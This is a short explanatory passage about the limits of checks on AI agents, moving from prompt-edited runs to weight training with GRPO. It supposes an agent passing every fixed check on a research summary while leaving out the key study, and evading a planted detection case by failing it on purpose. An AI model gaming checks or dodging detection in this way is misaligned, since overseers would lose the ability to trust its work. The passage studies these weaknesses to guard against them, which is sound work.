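Fixed checks catch only the problems their designers anticipated. If a developer checks the quotations, dates and links in a research summary, for example, the agent could pass every check and still leave out the most important study. A planted case can expose cheating by a method nobody thought of, but an agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing that case.

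Training a model's weights would make these safeguards harder to maintain. Wahi's runs lasted about five rounds each, and a person could read every proposed edit to the prompt. GRPO may update a policy hundreds of times, and a reviewer can't read changes to weights the way they can read edits to a prompt.
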